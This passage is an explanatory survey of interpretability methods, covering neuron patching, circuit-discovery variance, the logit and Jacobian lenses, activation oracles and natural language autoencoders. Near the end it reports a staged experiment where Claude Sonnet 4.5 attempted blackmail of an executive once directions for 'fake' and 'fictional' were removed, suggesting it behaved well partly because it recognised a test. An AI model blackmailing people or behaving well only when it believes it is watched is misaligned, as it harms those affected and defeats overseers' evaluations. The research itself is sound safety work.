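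When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The experiment showed no sign that the neurons carry information about Paris or any other particular city, although the earlier results would normally count as good evidence that they help the model recall capitals. Like the constant neuron in the lending example, they supply something the answer depends on.

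The second experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz wrote 20 of these and, for each of three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. For patching, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step alone (here, who the main character is) into the two-step question, at the last token of the prompt. An answer counted as flipped if the model then gave the answer to the first step a higher logit than the correct answer.

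| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed, across the flipped questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions that two non-overlapping subsets could each flip | 3 | 7 | 7 |

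All three models switched from "Scar" to "Simba", and none needed all 12 neurons to do so. For 17 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. An analyst who had found only one subset might have presented it as the explanation. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not check them by having the models write out their answers.

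Such alternatives seem to be more common when the model was close to changing its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. When the margin is small, many different small changes are each enough to reverse the answer. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds more widely, several different groups of neurons could each reverse a refusal with a small logit difference, like the bus driver's 1.6.

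Patching typically lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the intermediate name's by 4.1. Zero ablation of a separately selected group of neurons lowered the correct answer's logit more (5.4) and raised the intermediate name's less (2.7). The patched neurons therefore seem to carry some information about the first step. However, patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by 85% to 92%, about half the effect of the matching values, although these estimates are very uncertain. So part of the change from "Scar" to "Simba" is disruption that is not specific to Simba.

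Each group of neurons was specific to its question. When the same question was rephrased, the subsets kept almost the same order of strength, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other two-step questions, patching the same neurons typically reduced the margin by only 9% to 18%, even when the patched values came from the matching first step.

### How well attribution graphs predict the effects

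An analyst can test an attribution graph's numerical predictions by intervening on the model. In the lending graph, "missed payment" supplied 2.0 of the 3.0 entering "unreliable borrower", and each unit of "unreliable borrower" added 0.32 to the logit difference. If the analyst sets "missed payment" to 0, "unreliable borrower" should fall to 1.0, which lowers the logit difference by 2.0 × 0.32 = 0.64. Losing the direct contribution from "missed payment" to the output should lower it by another 0.32. The logit difference should therefore fall by 0.96 in total, from 1.60 to 0.64.

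The predicted fall in "unreliable borrower" is almost certain to occur, so it would tell the analyst very little. An arrow between two features measures a fixed, linear effect, and Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention weights frozen during their interventions, so they get the change in the next feature "for free". The analyst would learn more from checking whether that fall then removes 0.64 from the logit difference, because the original model may respond differently from the copy at that stage. For example, features that were inactive before the change could become active and dampen its effect.

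Ameisen and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. This suggests that the graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which, but the comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graphs correctly predict if a feature increases or decreases another's activation.

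In a broader test, the researchers disturbed the corrected copy and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in their internal vectors. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 would be an exact match. The appendix gives a range of 60% to 80% for the similarity after one layer, using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model.

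The errors compound in later layers. The predicted direction becomes gradually less accurate, while the predicted size can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the original model, unlike the copy, rescales its vectors after a disturbance. A long chain from an early feature to the output therefore needs to be tested separately.

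Most of the interventions on individual prompts nevertheless had the expected effects, probably in part because the tests were coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", reversing the sign of the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to get a clear one. They attribute the weak effect to the group having only one feature, which acted indirectly, but choosing a multiplier after seeing a weak result still makes it easier to get the expected effect.

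A convincing experimental result can mislead. When researchers suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This looks as if the model had added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and kept the tens digit from a separate route. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both experiments support the claim that one route handles the last digit, but the second counts against the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

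### What a successful intervention proves

If the lender's engineer sets a group of 18 "missed payment" neurons to zero and the answer changes to APPROVE, the engineer has shown that this change is enough to reverse this refusal. It doesn't follow that the neurons represent the missed payment, that the model needs all 18 of them, or that no other group would have the same effect.

Each of these gaps needs a different experiment. The engineer could test the label by patching in values from the same application with every payment made, which should lower the logit difference. Values from another applicant who also missed a payment should leave the difference roughly unchanged. If neither set of values changes it, the neurons are probably like those in the capitals experiment. Testing smaller subsets would show how many of the 18 neurons are needed, but there are 262,144 subsets, so the engineer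 would have to test a sample. To find other groups that reverse the refusal, the engineer would have to search beyond the original 18. The same questions apply to the small groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues used to change a model's answers about state capitals.

Outperforming 18 random neurons is also a weak test, because analysts choose a group whose members already seem to affect the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative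 hypotheses. The lender's engineer could repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with randomised weights, and should distrust the method if it again produced a convincing "missed payment" group.

Even a group of neurons that passes these tests explains only the refusal it was tested on. Yavuz's groups had much weaker effects on other questions, so the engineer would have to test the 18 neurons again before using them to explain why the model refused someone else.

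## Whether two analysts reach the same explanation

Yavuz found that two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each reverse the same answer, so two careful analysts could have reported different groups. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in circuit discovery, which looks for the subset of a model's parts and connections (the circuit) that carries out one behaviour. Because the analysis is mostly automated, researchers can repeat it thousands of times with different settings and count how often the results agree. A circuit usually covers a whole class of prompts rather than one output, but an analyst explaining the bus driver's refusal would face many of the same choices.

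### How software finds a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) summarises a way to solve it, which is to find all the names, remove duplicates and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads for this task by hand, through repeated interventions.

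Automated methods treat the model as a network of components joined by edges. An edge runs from one attention head or MLP to a later one that takes its output as input. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual steps:

1. The analyst collects prompts that represent the task and pairs each with an altered prompt that calls for a different answer.
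2. The analyst chooses a score for the behaviour, usually the logit difference.
3. For each prompt, the software estimates how much the score would change if an edge carried a replacement value, such as its value on the altered prompt.
4. The software averages these estimates over all the prompts and ranks the edges.
5. It then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves the behaviour when all the other edges carry replacement values. The usual target is at least 80%.

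The percentage in the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with every edge replaced) / (full model's score − score with every edge replaced)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, and replacing the values on every edge lowers it to −0.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.7 recovers 3.2 of the 4 points lost, so its faithfulness is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

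The methods differ mainly in how they carry out the third step. ACDC removes edges one at a time and checks the output after each removal. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its variant EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does. The faster methods can be much less accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size on a copying task in four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. But finding 75 circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours.

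### How the MIB benchmark scores the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit discovery methods on 12 combinations of model and task, including indirect object identification. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measures each circuit's faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains the two scores calculated from the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

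In September 2026, the best method on the official leaderboard had an average CPR of 5.6, and the runner-up had 1.95. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the best method, which learns a score for every edge. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, largely replaces the values on the edges outside the top ranks, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

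If the circuits matched the full model at every size, the CPR would be about 1, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the model did, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that favour the wrong answer. Arora and colleagues point out that very high values at some sizes can hide low values at others, and that large circuits account for most of the area.

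According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, CMD may be more useful when the aim is to explain everything the model does to produce a behaviour. In the lending case, a circuit that favoured refusing the bus driver five times as strongly as the full model did would have left out the parts of the model that counted in her favour. Neither score measures whether two analysts would find the same circuit.

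### Eighty-five perfect circuits in one small network

GPT-2 small's edges have about 10^9,781 possible subsets, so nobody can check them all, and the "smallest" circuit that search software reports is only the smallest one it found. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites complexity research by Adolfi and colleagues suggesting that there may be fundamental limits to what such searches can establish.

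Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its possible circuits as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for logic gates that could describe the neurons in each circuit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if an analyst counts it as "on" above 0.5, and AND if the analyst sets the cut-off at 1.5. A reading of the whole circuit is valid if each neuron's state follows from the states of the neurons that feed into it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

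Interventions did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched a network for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although there was no clear further drop after four gates. A language model uses the same parts for a huge number of tasks, which might also limit the alternatives. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

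Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They add that the existence of several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

### How the choice of prompts changes the circuit

Two analysts who study the same task will rarely use exactly the same prompts, but their circuits can be very similar if they draw the prompts at random from the same collection. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats circuit discovery with three random samples of prompts in four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The overlap between the circuits, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, was between 0.8 and 1.0.

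Other researchers have found EAP-IG less stable, and Wu and colleagues trace some of the instability to how it scores an edge. It multiplies the total change in the edge's activation by the average gradient. Suppose the gradient is 3 in the first half of the calculation and 0 in the second, while the activation stays constant in the first half and rises by 1 in the second. The change has no effect on the output, but EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Wu and colleagues instead propose multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, which gives 0. The circuits found by their method overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

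Different wordings cause larger differences, which a better scoring method doesn't remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and the circuits of one group shared almost no edges with those of the other. Circuits for indirect object identification also differed between sentence patterns. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

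Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in each box and then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

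High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. In May 2026, Rai and colleagues reported figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what happens when an analyst mixes two tasks in one set of prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
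| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts did well on both tasks, but 98% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of two mechanisms. In the lending case, an analyst who studied all kinds of refusals might get a faithful circuit that combines a mechanism for missed payments with another for recent moves. A second analyst who used only applications with missed payments would report a different explanation, and each would be right about the applications they had studied.

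Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them before looking for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, this grouping mostly separated the two variants. The circuits found from these groups clearly specialised in one variant or the other in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random.

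An analyst could look for a circuit for the bus driver's application alone, but faithfulness can be misleading for a single prompt. If altering her application changes the logit difference by only 0.1, a circuit that is off by 0.2 has an error of 200%. Wu and colleagues found a sentence for which a 31-edge circuit had an error of 27%, while some larger circuits had errors of around 8,000%. They attribute such extreme values mainly to dividing by a very small number, not to missing edges.

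### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

In August 2026, Mahale tested how much an explanation depends on the analyst's settings. Mahale simulated competent analysts who all use the same software to examine indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but who differ in seven choices. Every option for those choices comes from a published implementation.

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Objective used when scoring edges | 6 |
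| Type of replacement value for removed edges | 7 |
| Type of altered prompt | 4, for five of the seven replacement types |
| Measure used to judge the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the replacement types don't use altered prompts, so the second and third rows give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The total is 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 analyses. Mahale had planned to include a seventh objective, but it caused a software error every time.

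A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale modelled the claims on the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 analyses, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers, at 28.5%. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. With that overlap, two circuits of 200 edges would share about 15 edges, compared with about one for edges picked at random.

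Analysts who agree on only one setting would still often reach different explanations. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure to judge the circuit, the claims differed in 59.4% of pairs. Fixing any other single choice instead left at least 70% of pairs with different claims.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale left size out of the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits do contain some information about the model. But the 27.1% averages over very different cases. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always gave the same claim, which is not surprising since 10,000 edges are nearly a third of the model. For each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed when the claim also included the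 size class.

Mahale proposes a threshold for deciding whether such evidence is fit to file with a regulator. A provider would list the defensible analyses, run them and find the share that gives the most common claim. The evidence passes if

share of the most common claim ≥ 1 − tolerance

With tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the share has to reach 95%, 90% and 80% respectively. The 41.1% in this study is below all three thresholds. The simplest claim for an affected person, which concerns part of the input and has only two possible values, came closest at 72.9%. A provider could pass the test with a claim so vague that every analysis supports it, such as "the model uses several layers".

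The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale says it isn't obvious whether larger models would show more disagreement or less. A repeat on Pythia-160M was planned but had not yet been run. The threshold also removed analyses unevenly, so one measure, comprehensiveness (how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit), accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the intended 25%.

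The quality of the circuits may matter more. A third of the claims came from the smallest circuits, which had only 10 edges and got 51% of the sentences right, compared with 95% for the largest. A careful analyst would probably not report an explanation based on such a small circuit, but the study counts these claims the same as any others.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can contain different edges and still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for cases like this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering D after "A B C D … A B C". They kept the task the same, varied the words from rare to common, and used ACDC to find 75 circuits.

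When the researchers repeated the search in the largest model with new prompts from the same frequency band, the circuits overlapped by only 0.39. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, which is nearly the same, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To test what the differing edges do, they started with the edges common to all the bands and added those found for only one band. In the four larger models, the added edges raised accuracy on the other bands by 93–97% as much as on their own. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets of circuits (four bands and a mixed control) recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. They also moved the model's internal vector from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the same four models, the answer followed the moved vector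 at least 94% of the time.

These tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained tiny transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of the models, separate experiments confirmed that these two rules relied on different parts of the network. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in very small models.

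The circuits for the copying task were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers link this gap to the circuits from rarer words being larger. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement and again found that different circuits mostly worked on each other's prompts.

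Mahale considered whether the disagreement in GPT-2 small could have the same explanation. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong for 60% of sentences. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This is weak evidence, because many of the circuits were inaccurate. Even among accurate ones, two circuits could fail on different sentences and still use the same mechanism for the rest. In the copying task, most pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. This is also inconclusive, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 82% by chance.

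Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and used one main method, while Mahale changed the analyst's settings and used the faster family of methods. To decide between them, researchers would have to run the tests from the copying task on two circuits from Mahale's grid that are accurate and equal in size but lead to opposite claims, one about early layers and the other about late layers. If edges found under one setting improved the other circuit as much as the circuit they came from, the analyses would probably have found parts of the same mechanism.

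A researcher can also test whether the model has two separate routes to the answer by removing each circuit alone, then both together. If the behaviour stops only when both are gone, each claim describes a real route. In the copying task, removing one circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the others. The rest of the model therefore contained no complete second route, though other routes might share some of the removed circuit's components.

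Even if Mahale's circuits did the same job, "early layers" and "late layers" would still be contradictory statements in a regulator's file. The lender would do better to report what the circuits have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running discovery at least three times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. But their runs differed only in the prompts, and new samples of prompts accounted for almost none of the disagreement between claims in Mahale's study, so the lender would also have to vary the other settings.

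## Translating internal states into words

Circuits and attribution graphs consist of numbered parts, and someone has to label each part before a reader can make sense of the result. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. The simplest methods multiply the activation by a matrix to give each token a score, then list the tokens with the highest scores. More elaborate methods train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences.

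### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the last step of a model's calculation to the vector from an earlier layer:

logit lens scores at layer ℓ = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the output table that produces the logits. The top tokens are those the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

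*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15 the lens shows tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes a concept in the same way as the last one. This is roughly true of the late layers, but earlier layers use different encodings, so their readouts are often meaningless.

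### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Suppose someone changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. The final vector at that position, or at a later position t′, then changes by approximately

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) × δ

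The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the final vector responds to each number in the earlier one. On a single prompt, it reflects both the words an activation generally tends to bring up and the particular use the model makes of it there. To isolate the general tendency, the Anthropic team averages over many contexts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

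J-lens readout at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average includes later positions because a concept the model works out at one word may not affect its output until several words later. If J_ℓ left its input unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens followed by a softmax.

In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, and the output table uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "the". The activation at a middle layer is (0.2, 0.9), so the logit lens gives "the". If the later layers swap the two numbers on average, J_ℓ turns the activation into (0.9, 0.2), and the J-lens gives "spider".

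On the Gemma prompt, "Spiders" appears in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, earlier than in the logit lens. At layer 25 the readout shifts to words such as "legs" and "claws". Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it correctly answered as 49. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout first, followed by 42 and then 49. An older method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and is trained to match the model's final output. The team found that it tended to skip intermediate results and show the answer.

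*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) interprets the J-lens mathematically as an average over the outputs a model anticipates, and describes how nonlinear steps make the true relationship deviate from it. The lens therefore summarizes what an activation usually leads to, which may differ from what it leads to on a particular prompt.

### Swapping one word for another

In the lending case, the word "unreliable" might rank high in the J-lens at the end of the bus driver's application, even though it doesn't appear in the text. The analyst would then have a possible intermediate step, but would still need to test whether it affected the refusal.

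The J-lens makes such a test fairly simple because each token has its own direction in the residual stream. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out, a token's score before the softmax is the activation's inner product with that direction, divided by a rescaling factor. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to exchange one concept for another:

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions of the two tokens, c contains the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap would subtract 2.5 units of "spider" and add 2.5 of "ant".

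Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model would rarely produce that answer.

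However, the "spider" direction could contain a little of "8", so the swap might have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the model, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

They also built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part made up of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the representation's variance. Across 90 prompts, the swaps had these results:

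| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens directions | 60% |
| The part made up of J-lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore came from the small part that the J-lens captures. The swaps were less reliable in a wider test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. They produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, as was common for number words.

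### Words that appear but have no effect

In another experiment, the model read passages in Spanish that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

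A word in the readout is therefore weak evidence about why the model gave an output. For stronger evidence in the lending case, the analyst would have to replace "unreliable" with a word like "reliable" and check whether the logit difference fell.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to say the answer. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising and translating. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment labelling were almost unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A one-word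 loan decision might or might not depend on these directions, and Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict which.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. If it contained "partner", "debt" and "missed", the lender's analyst couldn't tell whose debt it was or who had missed a payment.

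In roughly the first third of layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens can't read their encoding. Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to them. About 25 J-lens directions are typically meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, but it also includes whatever kept the model writing in Spanish.

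Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) came with open code, a demonstration on open models and comments from invited experts. One of the experts, an interpretability researcher, found the swaps in multi-step reasoning the most convincing evidence. The researcher rated the J-lens as about as useful as sparse autoencoders and easier to use, but better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The researcher also expected it to miss some concepts and show others that weren't there.

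The reviewer was more cautious about an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive in a staged scenario. The model never did so in 180 runs, but it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues concluded that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. But after the removal, the model also wrote that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%. The reviewer noted that the removal might just have stopped the model from writing such words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards.

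The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to calculate the average. On some questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the two directions may not be fully separate there. Fitting a rougher lens with four prompts to a model of 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight H200 processors. Once the lens is fitted, each readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step, so the J-lens requires much less compute than training a transcoder.

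### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after three placeholders. Early in the oracle's own calculation, they add a saved activation v to the vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

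h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples with known answers, of three types:

- questions about the hidden instructions a chat assistant had received, such as what tone it should use;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The third type needs no human labels, so researchers can produce it from any text. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and the equivalent of 90 hours on one H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

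Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles mainly on secrets that researchers had planted in models, so the right answers were known. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle also identified that a model had been trained on risky financial advice. It did so using the difference between the model's activations on an innocuous prompt before and after that training.

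These tests show that an oracle can find information that isn't in the prompt, but none starts with an unexplained output from ordinary use. The closest case was an informal experiment in which an oracle could identify false statements a model had made up, though prompting a model also worked well. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

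The question can also suggest the answer. If the lender's analyst asks "Does the model consider this applicant unreliable?", the oracle can produce a plausible yes from the question alone.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither a question nor a set of correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two models. A verbalizer takes in an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation as ĥ. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

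score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − average activation‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. The verbalizer at first produces nonsense, so the researchers have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model might be using to predict the next words of a text. They train the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4. They then train the two models together, using reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and a penalty to discourage it from drifting into unreadable text. The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, scored between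 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to investigate a real fault before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

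This pattern led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples, which supports their account of where the behaviour came from. Retraining the model without those examples would test that account more directly.

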